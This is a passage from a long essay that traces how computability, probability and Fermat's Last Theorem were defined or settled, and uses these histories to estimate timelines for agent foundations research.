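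From there he showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. For each machine, he also constructed a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when that machine prints a 0. A procedure for deciding whether a formula is provable would therefore determine whether a machine ever prints a 0. No such procedure exists, so the decision problem has no solution.

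Emil Post, a mathematician in New York, published a third proposal in 1936. He described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or unmarks them according to a list of instructions. This is almost a Turing machine. Post knew of the work in Princeton but not of Turing's. According to Soare, Post offered no universal machine and no argument that his worker could carry out every procedure, and he expected but did not prove that his definition would agree with the others.

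### Why Gödel changed his answer

Church had two kinds of support for his definition in 1935. Kleene had found a lambda expression for every calculable function he had tried, and Church and Kleene, with help from Rosser, had proved that the lambda-definable functions and the recursive functions are the same. Church thought that the agreement of "two such widely different" definitions strengthened the case. Gödel was not convinced, even though one of the definitions was largely his own. Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935 that Gödel's only suggestion had been to state axioms for the accepted properties of calculability and work from them. Church had offered in reply to prove that any definition Gödel found even partly satisfactory would fall within lambda-definability.

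Church also gave a more general argument. A calculation proceeds in steps, each of which produces a new expression from those already written. Church showed that if every step is recursive, the whole calculation is recursive too. The weak point is the assumption that every step is recursive, since anyone who doubts that all calculable functions are recursive can doubt this as well. Church answered in a footnote that without an assumption of this sort, it was hard to see how the notion of an algorithm could have any exact meaning. Even if he was right, that gives no reason to think this particular assumption is true.

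Turing's 1936 argument began with what a "computer", which then meant a person, does when calculating on paper. The person can use only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The person can also take in only a limited number of symbols at once, and has to count to distinguish a row of fifteen nines from a row of sixteen. The number of relevant states of mind is finite for similar reasons. Any calculation can therefore be divided into steps that are hard to imagine dividing further, and a machine can carry out each one. For readers who disliked talk of states of mind, Turing offered a variant that replaces them with written notes. The person writes a note after every step explaining how to continue, and then leaves.

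Turing admitted that all such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", but his rely on intuitions about eyesight, memory and paper, which readers can judge for themselves. Church wrote in *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* that Turing's definition made the link with the ordinary notion of computability "evident immediately", though he found the other two definitions better suited to formal work in logic.

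Soare says that Gödel accepted Turing's definition quickly, and quotes an undated note from the 1930s in which Gödel wrote that Turing had established the correct definition "beyond any doubt". Most of Gödel's other statements come from 1946 or later, so it is hard to tell exactly how quickly he accepted it. Those statements are consistent, though, and in 1968 he wrote that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him.

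In 1946 he also praised the definition for avoiding the following defect, and called this "a kind of miracle". Suppose a definition admits only functions with a value for every input, and a fixed procedure can list them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is calculable, but it differs from each fₙ at n, so the definition has left it out. The primitive recursive functions have this defect, and so does every other class of the same type.

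The diagonal argument doesn't refute Turing's definition because some machines never output a value. If machine n runs forever on input n, then a machine that tries to add 1 to its result also runs forever, so the two need not differ. When Kleene heard of Church's first proposal, he tried to refute it with the diagonal argument and failed for this reason. He turned the failed refutation into a new theorem about programs that refer to themselves.

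The proofs of equivalence then gave Church's definition the support that his own arguments had failed to give it. In an appendix dated August 1936, Turing outlined a proof that his machines compute exactly the lambda-definable sequences. Anyone who accepted his analysis of the human calculator now had to accept that Church had also picked out the right functions and had answered the decision problem correctly. Logicians could also use whichever definition suited the task. Gödel still thought that only Turing had explained why these were the right functions.

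### Four marks of a solved definition problem

The episode suggests four marks by which to recognise a solved definition problem:

1. Definitions that people reached independently turn out to agree.
2. The definition is convincing on its own terms, because a reader can see why it captures the informal notion.
3. It settles questions that were open before.
4. Other people build on it.

Carnap's requirements for explication, described earlier, overlap with these four. A convincing definition resembles the old notion in the respects that matter, and a fruitful one settles questions and supports further work. His list doesn't include agreement between definitions. Each of the four can mislead on its own.

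Two definitions can agree and still both be too narrow. The primitive recursive functions, for example, are also the functions that a program can compute if it has to fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop begins. This second definition doesn't mention recursion, yet both leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable. So Gödel was right in 1935 to want more than agreement. People in the same circle may also overlook the same things, and people at Princeton had worked on both of Church's definitions. Turing's agreement with them was stronger evidence because he had started elsewhere and reasoned differently.

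Even an inconsistent principle can convince a very careful thinker. In the late nineteenth century, the logician Gottlob Frege found it obvious, as most people would, that every property determines a set, the set of all things that have the property. He tried to derive arithmetic from a principle of this kind. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, so the principle was inconsistent.

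Turing's own definition needed a repair too. He had called a real number computable if a machine can print its digits. In a correction published in 1937, he considered a rule that yields closer and closer fractions above and below a number. Such a rule seems enough to compute the number, but to print the first binary digit, a machine must establish whether the number is less than ½, and the fractions may close in on ½ without ever showing which side the number is on. Turing constructed cases in which finding that digit would mean determining whether some machine ever prints a 0. He therefore changed how a sequence of digits represents a number, which left the class of computable numbers the same. His analysis of calculation survived. The mistake was in how he had extended it to real numbers, and most readers would have missed it.

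Gödel and the logician Robin Gandy each raised the possibility of procedures that do not reduce to Turing's basic steps (Israel, 2002, *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*). Gödel argued late in life that a mind keeps developing and so may not be limited to a finite number of states. Gandy, who had been Turing's student, considered machines that, unlike a human calculator, change many symbols at once. He proved that under certain physical restrictions such machines still compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot. *Effective Computation by Human and Machine* argues that Gandy's restrictions do not cover every finite machine, and that computer scientists now use "effective computation" for what machines can do and no longer for what people can do. If so, Turing solved the problem that he and Hilbert faced, and some later disputes are about a related notion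 with the same name.

It is a good sign when a definition settles open questions, but only if the answers come from proofs. In 2006 astronomers settled whether Pluto is a planet by decree, when they defined the word. A sceptic in 1935 would have found Church's result on the decision problem uncomfortably similar. Mathematicians can test a proposed procedure without defining "procedure", but a proof that no procedure exists is only as good as its definition of one. So Gödel's doubts about Church's definition extended to the theorem that Church had proved with it. After Turing's paper, the same definition settled a good deal. Gödel noted that it finally made clear what a "formal system" is, which let him extend his incompleteness theorems from particular kinds of system to every consistent one with a certain amount of arithmetic. Hilbert's tenth problem, which had first called for such a definition,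 remained open for decades more, until 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that it has no solution, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

The history of calculus shows that people can also work for a very long time with a notion that nobody has defined. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reasoned with infinitely small quantities, which they treated as zero in some steps and as nonzero in others. George Berkeley pointed out the inconsistency in 1734, but mathematicians kept using calculus. They worked out the motions of planets and the vibrations of strings long before Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass replaced infinitely small quantities with exact limits in the nineteenth century. A researcher in agent foundations could take some comfort from this, since the field might produce useful results before completing its definitions, although Newton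 and his successors could check their results against astronomical observations.

Work building on the definition of computability was slow to start, and an observer in 1938 would have seen little of it. In 1939 Turing briefly described a machine that can consult an "oracle", an unspecified source of answers to some problem that no ordinary machine can solve. The idea lets logicians compare unsolvable problems by asking which would become solvable if they had the answers to another. Soare calls the passage one of the most important and most obscure in computability theory. Post took up the idea in the 1940s, and it became central to the subject.

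The date of the solution depends on what counts as solving the problem. Two definitions were known to agree by 1935, one that convinced Gödel appeared in 1936, and a wider group was building on it by the mid-1940s. These dates span about ten years, which is short compared with the history of most famous problems. 1936 is a reasonable choice, because by the end of that year the definition was convincing, agreed with the others and had been used to settle the decision problem.

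Post described the link between his definition and the ordinary notion of computability as a "working hypothesis" in need of continual verification, so he would have resisted calling the problem solved. In a review of Post's paper, Church objected that the ordinary notion has no exact meaning, so a hypothesis about it has none either, and that it is simpler to adopt the definition. On Post's view, a definition problem is never completely solved, but the definition becomes harder to doubt with every year that passes without a counterexample. After ninety years, nobody has found a calculation that a person could carry out by rule and a Turing machine could not. A forecaster can record the same entry under either view, as long as they remember that in 1937 Post's hypothesis had been tested for only one year.

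### Eight years, a handful of people, three answers

The definition took 8 years if we count from Hilbert and Ackermann's textbook, 36 from Hilbert's tenth problem, and 265 from the calculating machine that Leibniz designed in 1671. Only a few people were central to the work. Hoare (2016) names Church, Kleene, Post and Turing as the principal investigators, and Soare adds Gödel. In 1931 all of them except Post were under thirty, and Turing was a teenager. Adding Herbrand, Rosser, von Neumann, Newman and Hilbert's circle brings the total to about a dozen.

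Three of these people published answers within about eighteen months of each other. One explanation is that the tools had matured, so any able person who took up the problem in the mid-1930s was likely to solve it. A rough calculation supports this. If the chance of a solution had been steady at about 1 in 36 each year from 1900, the chance of a second person independently finding one within a year of Church's announcement, as Turing did, would also have been about 1 in 36. It's more likely that the yearly chance of a solution had risen sharply a few years earlier.

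Gödel's 1931 paper is the obvious cause. Church's proof uses his code numbers directly, and Turing's method of encoding a machine as a number follows the same idea. Soare adds that Gödel had shown Hilbert could be wrong, which made it easier to suspect that the decision problem had no solution. The three answers were therefore less independent than they look, because the people who gave them had learned from the same few publications.

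Post's earlier work complicates this account. In the early 1920s he studied formal systems as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. He anticipated a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and found a problem he believed no procedure could solve, about a decade before Gödel and fifteen years before Church and Turing. He did not publish, partly because he thought he first needed a full analysis of the procedures a human mind can set up. His description of the work appeared only in 1965, after his death. Many of the technical tools must therefore have been available by about 1921. Between then and 1935, Hilbert made the question famous, Gödel published an example of how to answer such questions, and more people began working on it.

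In 1934, Church had a definition of computability based on substitutions, and Gödel had one based on equations. Neither had set out to match the other's definition, and Gödel trusted neither, but within about a year Church and Kleene had proved that the two described the same functions. For a forecaster, this kind of agreement is more useful than simultaneous discovery, which is of limited use because it becomes visible only when the second person announces the answer, and by then the problem is solved. In an unsolved problem such as agent foundations, the corresponding sign would be that two research groups with different starting points turn out to have defined the same class of systems, while critics still find both definitions unconvincing.

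## Deciding when the clock starts: the foundations of probability

Computability took 8, 36 or 265 years to define, depending on when you start counting. Probability is even harder to date. People calculated chances correctly for almost three centuries before 1933, when Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms that mathematicians now use. Two forecasters could both get the dates right and still record this case as 279 years and 31 years.

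### Equally likely cases

In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about a gambling problem. Two players each stake 32 coins on a match that goes to the first to win three games, and each player has an even chance of winning any game. They have to stop when one of them leads by two games to one, and they want to divide the 64 coins fairly. Pascal considered the next game. If the leader wins it, he takes all 64 coins, and if he loses it, the score is level and his fair share is 32. So he is sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of the other 32, which is worth 16, and his share is 48. Fermat counted cases instead. Two more games would certainly finish the match. They can go in four equally likely ways, and the leader wins the match in three of them, so his share is three quarters of 64, which is also 48.

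Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre, in books published in 1713 and 1718 respectively, defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of cases. De Moivre derived two rules from this definition. If two events can't both happen, the chance that one or the other happens is the sum of their chances. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second once the first has happened. Bernoulli also proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace based his 1812 treatise on the same definition. According to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), the main history of how Kolmogorov arrived at his axioms, the definition was dominant for 200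 years.

Cut the Knot's *Bertrand's Paradox* points out that the definition is circular, because "equally likely" already means "equally probable". The definition also needs a finite number of cases. Nineteenth-century mathematicians extended it to infinitely many cases by comparing lengths, areas or volumes instead of counting. For example, a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board has one chance in two of landing on the left half. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a textbook with several examples in which this method gives contradictory answers.

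### Bertrand's chord

A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. If someone draws a chord at random, what is the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? (Bertrand himself asked for the chance that it is shorter, but later writers turned the question round.)

Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle then passes at a distance of ½ from the centre. Chords get longer as they pass closer to the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when its distance from the centre is less than ½. There are at least three ways to draw it at random:

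1. Choose two endpoints at random on the circumference. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side if the second endpoint falls on the arc opposite the first. The chance is 1/3.
2. Choose a radius in any direction, choose a point at random along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than the side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The chance is 1/2.
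3. Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than the side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of radius ½, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

The arithmetic is correct in all three. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bertrand paradox* explains that the answer depends on which parameters one uses to locate the chord. Let r be a distance between 0 and 1. The chance that the chord passes within r of the centre is (2/π) arcsin r by the first method, r by the second and r² by the third, and putting r = ½ gives the three answers. Someone who knows nothing about the distance also knows nothing about its square, but the two can't both be evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the distance is evenly spread, its square is below ¼ half the time.

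Under the principle of indifference, we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to prefer one to another. Bertrand concluded that his question about the chords of a circle was ill-posed, and that "at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many cases. Infinity may not be essential to the puzzle, since *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) sets up versions with a finite set of equally likely chords. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further than Bertrand, arguing that indifference requires only that the probabilities stay the same when the circle is turned, which allows every answer from 0 to 1.

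The dispute continues. Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the set of chords has no natural measure of size, so the principle cannot be applied until someone supplies one, and the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, replied to Shackel's later objections by separating two problems. The easy one is to specify what is physically thrown. A stick gives a probability of 1/2, two pebbles on the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble inside the circle gives 1/4. The hard one is to say what "at random" means when nobody knows how the stick is thrown, and he answers it by averaging over all ways of throwing. He shows that the average is uniform as long as it favours no stretch of the scale over another of equal length. But he also proves that averaging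 cannot determine which stretches count as equal, and he concludes that this has to come from the physical set-up, which is close to Bertrand's view.

### Hilbert's request and Lebesgue's tool

In the sixth of his 1900 problems, Hilbert asked for axioms like those of geometry for the parts of physics in which mathematics already had a leading role, above all probability and mechanics. He cited Georg Bohlmann, who in lectures on life insurance had called de Moivre's two rules axioms instead of theorems.

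Two years later Henri Lebesgue completed a dissertation on length, area and integration. He built on work by Émile Borel, who in the 1890s had found a way to measure very scattered sets of numbers. The fractions between 0 and 1, for example, are so thickly spread that any finite set of intervals covering them has a total length of at least 1. But we can list them as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on, and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on, halving the length each time. These lengths add up to ε, which we can make as small as we like, so the fractions have measure 0. Lebesgue extended Borel's method to a far wider class of sets. His measure is countably additive, which means that if we divide a set into an endless sequence of separate pieces, the sizes of the pieces add up to the size of the whole.

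Borel showed in 1909 why probability needed measure theory. An endless series of fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. "The first toss is heads" corresponds to the upper half of the interval, which has length ½, and in general the chance of an event is the measure of the corresponding set of numbers. Borel stated that the numbers whose share of 1s converges to ½ have measure 1, which means that the frequency of heads converges to ½ with probability 1. Bernoulli's theorem had covered only long finite series, one length at a time.

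Borel was reluctant to use measure theory here because he doubted that anyone could choose a real number at random when most real numbers have no definition. He gave an imperfect proof without measure theory, and others supplied rigorous ones over the next five years. Measure theory also dealt only with length, area and volume until 1915, when Maurice Fréchet showed that most of it works for sets of any kind.

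Meanwhile several people had responded to Hilbert. Rudolf Laemmel (1904) and Ugo Broggi (1907) wrote dissertations on axioms for probability. Broggi, Hilbert's student, wrongly claimed that if probabilities add for finitely many cases, they must also add for infinitely many. In 1917 Sergei Bernstein started from qualitative axioms about propositions. In 1922 Evgeny Slutsky suggested removing both equally likely cases and the word "probability" from the mathematics, and calling the numbers "valences". Hugo Steinhaus published axioms for endless coin tossing in 1923.

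### Von Mises's random sequences

In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a different kind of foundation, in which he defined random sequences first and derived probability from them. His "collective" is an endless sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions. The first is that the frequency of each outcome approaches a fixed number, which is by definition its probability. The second is that the frequency approaches the same number in any subsequence selected without knowing the outcomes in advance, which means that no gambler can improve the odds by choosing when to bet. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … meets the first condition but fails the second, because selecting every second term can give only 1s.

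The difficulty was to say which selection rules are allowed. If every set of positions is allowed, we can select exactly the positions of the 1s, so there are no collectives. In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any list of selection rules, even an infinite one. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a natural choice, the rules that are computable in the sense he and Turing had defined in 1936. That definition came seventeen years after von Mises needed it.

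Jean Ville had already found a worse problem in 1939. Von Mises's gambler only decides when to bet, but a real gambler can also change the stakes. Ville constructed a collective in which the frequency of heads approaches a half, as it should, but heads never fall behind tails. In real tossing, tails will take the lead at some point with probability 1. Ville's sequence meets both conditions but isn't random, because a gambler who varies the stakes can make unlimited profit from it without ever going into debt.

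Most mathematicians had turned against collectives by then. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) reports that five leading mathematicians spoke against them as a foundation at a meeting in Geneva in 1937, and that apparently nobody defended them. Per Martin-Löf, who had studied with Kolmogorov in Moscow, repaired the idea in 1966 by defining a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. His definition excludes Ville's sequence, but it uses measure theory, so it rests on the theory that von Mises had hoped to replace. The problem took 47 years to solve if it was only to define a random sequence, but von Mises also wanted to found probability on such sequences, and he failed to do that.

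### Kolmogorov's axioms

Kolmogorov's *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("Basic Concepts of Probability Theory") appeared in 1933 and has 62 pages. It starts with a set E of possible outcomes and treats events as subsets of E. For two tosses of a coin, E contains HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "the same result twice" is the subset containing HH and TT. In slightly modernised form, the axioms are:

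1. If A and B are events, so are "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
2. E is an event.
3. Every event A has a number P(A), its probability, which is not negative.
4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
6. If each of an endless sequence of events lies inside the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities approach 0.

The sixth axiom matters only when there are infinitely many events. Given the other five, it is equivalent to countable additivity. Kolmogorov adopted it because it had proved expedient, without claiming that it was true of the world. He called infinite models idealisations and said that he limited himself "arbitrarily" to those that satisfy the axiom. Bruno de Finetti, who understood probability as a person's degree of belief, never accepted the axiom.

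The definition no longer uses equally likely cases, so it isn't circular. Borel's theorem about endless tossing follows from the axioms. Kolmogorov also explained another of Bertrand's paradoxes, about two random points on a sphere. The chance that they lie within a sixth of a degree of each other is about 2 in a million if we compare areas on the sphere, but about 9 in ten thousand if we first fix the great circle through both points and compare arcs along it. Borel had located the error in the second method. A thin bundle of great circles through the first point is widest 90 degrees away from it, so the second point is more likely to lie there than close by. Kolmogorov added that a great circle has probability 0, and that it makes no sense to ask for a probability given an event of probability 0 unless we say which set of alternatives the event comes from.

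All three ways of drawing the chord, however, satisfy all six axioms. Mathematicians can work out what follows from a choice of P, but they can't derive that choice from the axioms.

The axioms also leave open what a probability is. Kolmogorov thought of it as a frequency, and he connected the mathematics to experience with two principles. Over many repetitions, an event's frequency will almost certainly be close to its probability, and an event with a very small probability will almost certainly not happen on a single trial. Few later authors took up these principles. By 1939 the philosopher Ernest Nagel could list nine possible interpretations of the same mathematics. If P is read as a degree of belief, only a logically omniscient reasoner can obey the axioms, which leads to the trouble with the distant digit of π.

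The end date is also less definite than it looks. The book was a synthesis of existing ideas, as Shafer and Vovk stress, and it had gaps. For example, its construction could not give a probability to the event that a randomly moving particle follows an unbroken path. Joseph Doob closed the main gaps in 1953. Mark Kac, a student in Lwów when the book came out, remembered that its abstractness frightened him away. The axioms became dominant only after the Second World War. If the problem counts as solved only once other people build on the definition, which is the last of the four marks of a solved definition problem, the solution might be dated twenty years later.

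### 279, 33 or 31 years

If we keep 1933 as the end, each of the three obvious starting dates gives a measure of something different. People worked with probability for 279 years after Pascal and Fermat's letters before it had satisfactory foundations. That figure is a poor measure of how hard the foundations were to find, because for most of that time nobody was looking. Finding them took 33 years from Hilbert's sixth problem, when a leading mathematician asked for axioms, and this is the figure a funder or a young researcher would want. It took 31 years from Lebesgue's dissertation, which made the main tool available.

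The last figure is the hardest to use in advance. In 1902 nobody could have been sure that probability needed a theory of length, and Borel, who knew both subjects as well as anyone, resisted the idea. Historians can also disagree about which tool was decisive. Fréchet said in 1937 that everything needed had come together with Borel's work of 1909, which would be 24 years before Kolmogorov's book. Counting from Fréchet's own work of 1915 gives 18 years. Kolmogorov's general treatment of conditional probability relied on a theorem that Otton Nikodym published in 1930, three years before the book.

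The starting event also has to be the same kind of event in each case. MIRI's 2014 agenda was an explicit request, like Hilbert's, so the 12 years since then should be compared with probability's 33. Counting from 1943, when Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed their definition of purpose, gives 83 years, which should be compared with the 279. Mixing the two kinds of starting event can make agent foundations look very young (12 years against 279) or long overdue (83 against 33). Agent foundations has no figure to compare with the 31, because nobody knows whether the tool it needs exists yet.

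### Useful before it had foundations

In 1693 Edmond Halley used death records from Breslau to work out what a lifelong pension should cost at each age. From 1762 a London society sold life insurance at premiums that depended on the customer's age. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann explained why heat does not flow from cold things to hot ones by arguing that such a flow is overwhelmingly improbable. British statisticians reasoned directly about frequencies and saw no puzzle to solve. None of them had Kolmogorov's axioms, and most of what they did with probability needed no correction.

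As with calculus, people could use probability without foundations because they could find their mistakes in practice. An insurer who underestimates the death rate sees too many claims and raises premiums. Bertrand's chord problem didn't hurt insurers, because they could use records of actual deaths instead of guessing what "at random" means. AI safety work can proceed in the same way as long as errors show up while people can still correct them. The founders of agent foundations doubted that this would hold for very capable systems, and the history of insurance is not evidence either way.

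The long period of use also made the foundations easier to find. Kolmogorov's fifth axiom is de Moivre's addition rule of 1718, which insurers and gamblers had tested in practice for two centuries. He knew his axioms had to reproduce a large body of accepted results. Agent foundations has some accepted results from decision theory and game theory, but no comparable record of successful use with agents that are part of the world they reason about. If probability owed its foundations to its record of use, the 33 years from Hilbert's problem to Kolmogorov's axioms are too optimistic a guide for agent foundations.

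### Missing tools or missing people

The foundations of probability seem to have been delayed by the lack of measure theory, much as von Mises's work was delayed by the lack of a theory of computability. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, offered a different explanation of such delays in a 2013 LessWrong post, *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. He argued that many ideas are discovered long after they become possible because few people have a reason to look for them. Researchers who do care about a neglected question should therefore not assume that progress will be hard.

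Muehlhauser's examples vary in quality. He wrote that philosophers did not seriously discuss normative uncertainty, meaning how to act when unsure which moral view is right, until 1989, though the tools existed in Jeremy Bentham's day. But Catholic theologians had argued over a version of the question since 1577, when Bartolomé de Medina held that one may act on a probable moral opinion even if the opposite is more probable. Pascal himself attacked that doctrine in the 1650s. Muehlhauser also wrote that philosophers began only in 2003 to update causal decision theory, which tells agents to choose acts by their effects, to take account of a new kind of cause-and-effect diagram. But Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour had applied such diagrams to the theory in 1994, a year after the book that developed the diagrams.

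Two others hold up better. I. J. Good argued in 1959 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and no professional philosopher examined the argument at length until David Chalmers did in 2010, although Nick Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s. The other is a result of 2013 on how a system of logic can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Muehlhauser traced its ingredients to the 1940s. The proof uses an extension, made in the early 1950s, of a theorem from 1941, so a delay of about sixty years is fair. One of the people behind the result replied that he had overstated its significance. (The fifth example, a theory of rationality that he dated to 2013, comes without a date for its tools.)

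One reader added a better case from physics. In 1935 Albert Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. John Bell's 1964 theorem made the issue testable, and it needs only first-year university mathematics. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, disagreed with the whole picture. Almost all his promising ideas had turned out to be taken already, and he made progress mainly on problems that needed several tools few people in his field knew. One of his papers needed three such tools. He thought the tools for a problem might all exist for years before one person knew them all.

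The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If a tool was missing | If few people looked |
|---|---|---|
| What the solution uses | something recent | only old materials |
| Earlier attempts | several, by able people | hardly any |
| Who finds it | several people at about the same time | one person, often alone |
| Effect of more researchers | small until the tool arrives | large at once |

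The foundations of probability fit the first column after 1900. Able people tried repeatedly, the sixth axiom came from recent mathematics, and Stanisław Ulam and Francesco Cantelli announced their own abstract theories in 1932. The second column is a better fit for the period before 1900, since de Moivre could have called his rules axioms, but nobody did so until Bohlmann's lectures.

Inattention played some part even in the later years. In 1919 Percy Daniell, an Englishman working in Houston, proved the essential content of one of Kolmogorov's main theorems without thinking of probability. In 1921 he published a theory of the random motion of particles that nobody noticed until the 1970s. Paul Lévy recalled in old age that he had gradually got used to Kolmogorov's basic idea from 1924 onwards but had not thought to publish "so simple an idea". Shafer and Vovk advise caution about this recollection,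 since Lévy's memoir gives the impression that he had thought of everything first.

Muehlhauser admitted that decision theory didn't fit his explanation. Able people had worked on it for decades and could build a reputation on it, yet participants in a MIRI workshop in September 2013 still found plenty of easy results, and he could not say why.

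## Counting the people: Fermat's Last Theorem and the size of teams

How long a problem takes also depends on how many people work on it, which is harder to measure than the number of years. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example of what a headcount can miss, though it is a poor guide to how long agent foundations will take. Andrew Wiles finished the proof working almost alone, but he used tools that several generations of mathematicians had built, mostly for other purposes.

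### Kummer's ideal numbers

Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solution for n above 2, and added that the margin was too narrow for his proof. He left a proof only for n = 4. Leonhard Euler proved the case n = 3 in 1770, apart from a gap that others filled, and by 1839 mathematicians had proved the cases 5 and 7. Every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for 4 and the odd primes, but there are infinitely many odd primes.

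In March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he could prove every case of the theorem at once. He used complex numbers to split aᵖ + bᵖ into p factors. If two whole numbers have no common factor and their product is a square, each must be a square, as with 4 × 9 = 36. Similarly, if Lamé's p factors have no common factor and multiply to cᵖ, each should be a pth power, which leads to a contradiction. The argument assumes that a number has only one factorisation into primes. Joseph Liouville immediately objected that this might not hold for Lamé's complex numbers.

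Ernst Kummer already knew that factorisation was not always unique. In a simpler system than his, the numbers u + v√−5 with u and v integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Kummer fixed this kind of problem by adding "ideal numbers", extra factors that the original system lacks. Here three of them, P, Q and R, give 2 = P², 3 = QR, 1 + √−5 = PQ and 1 − √−5 = PR, so both factorisations of 6 become P²QR.

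Kummer used ideal numbers to prove the theorem in 1847 for a large class of exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. His successors extended the method by hand and later by computer, reaching every exponent up to about 4 million by 1993, but no such calculation could cover all exponents. The by-products mattered more than these partial results, and Rubin and Silverberg (1994) wrote in *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* that attempts to prove Fermat's claim had produced much of modern number theory.

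### Frey's curve

The successful route began with a question unrelated to Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama, a young Japanese mathematician, posed 36 problems, two of which suggested a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms. His friend Goro Shimura later made the connection precise. An elliptic curve consists of the solutions of an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x². A modular form is an exceptionally symmetric function that we can write as an infinite sum of powers of a variable q.

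Ribet, in *Galois representations and modular forms*, uses this curve as an example of the connection. For each prime p, let x and y run through the numbers from 0 to p − 1, count the pairs for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder on division by p, and subtract the count from p:

| Prime p | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| p minus solutions | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

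Now take the infinite product q(1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)²…, which is a modular form, and multiply it out:

q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

The numbers in front of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ match the bottom row of the table, and the agreement continues for larger primes. A curve that matches a modular form in this way is called modular. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

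In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey connected this conjecture to Fermat. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution after all. Frey considered the curve

y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ),

as Yves Hellegouarch had done years earlier. The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aⁿ or −bⁿ. The differences between these three values are aⁿ, bⁿ and aⁿ + bⁿ, which is cⁿ, so all three are exact nth powers. Frey thought that such a strange curve could not be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre proved part of this in 1985 and identified what was missing, and Kenneth Ribet supplied it in the summer of 1986. Modular forms of the relevant kind each have a whole number called a level, which is 11 for the product above. Ribet proved that if Frey's curve were modular, there would also have to be a modular form of level 2, but there are none below level 11.

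The whole proof is then a short chain:

1. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some positive whole numbers, where n is a prime and at least 5.
2. Then Frey's curve exists.
3. By Ribet's theorem, Frey's curve is not modular.
4. By the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, every elliptic curve is modular.
5. These two statements contradict each other, so there are no such numbers.

In 1986 only the fourth step lacked a proof. Proving it for "semistable" curves, a large class that includes Frey's, was enough. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) points out that the theorem Wiles later proved about semistable curves does not depend on Frey's curve.

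### Seven years of work and one of repair

In 1986 most number theorists, including Ribet, thought the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was out of reach. Andrew Wiles, a 33-year-old Princeton professor who knew elliptic curves well, had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since childhood. Ribet's theorem made that ambition respectable by linking it to the conjecture, which was central enough to number theory that a specialist could justify spending years on it. Wiles dropped most of his other research and told almost nobody what he was working on. In early 1993 he told one colleague, Nick Katz. In June he announced a proof of the conjecture for semistable curves at the end of three lectures in Cambridge.

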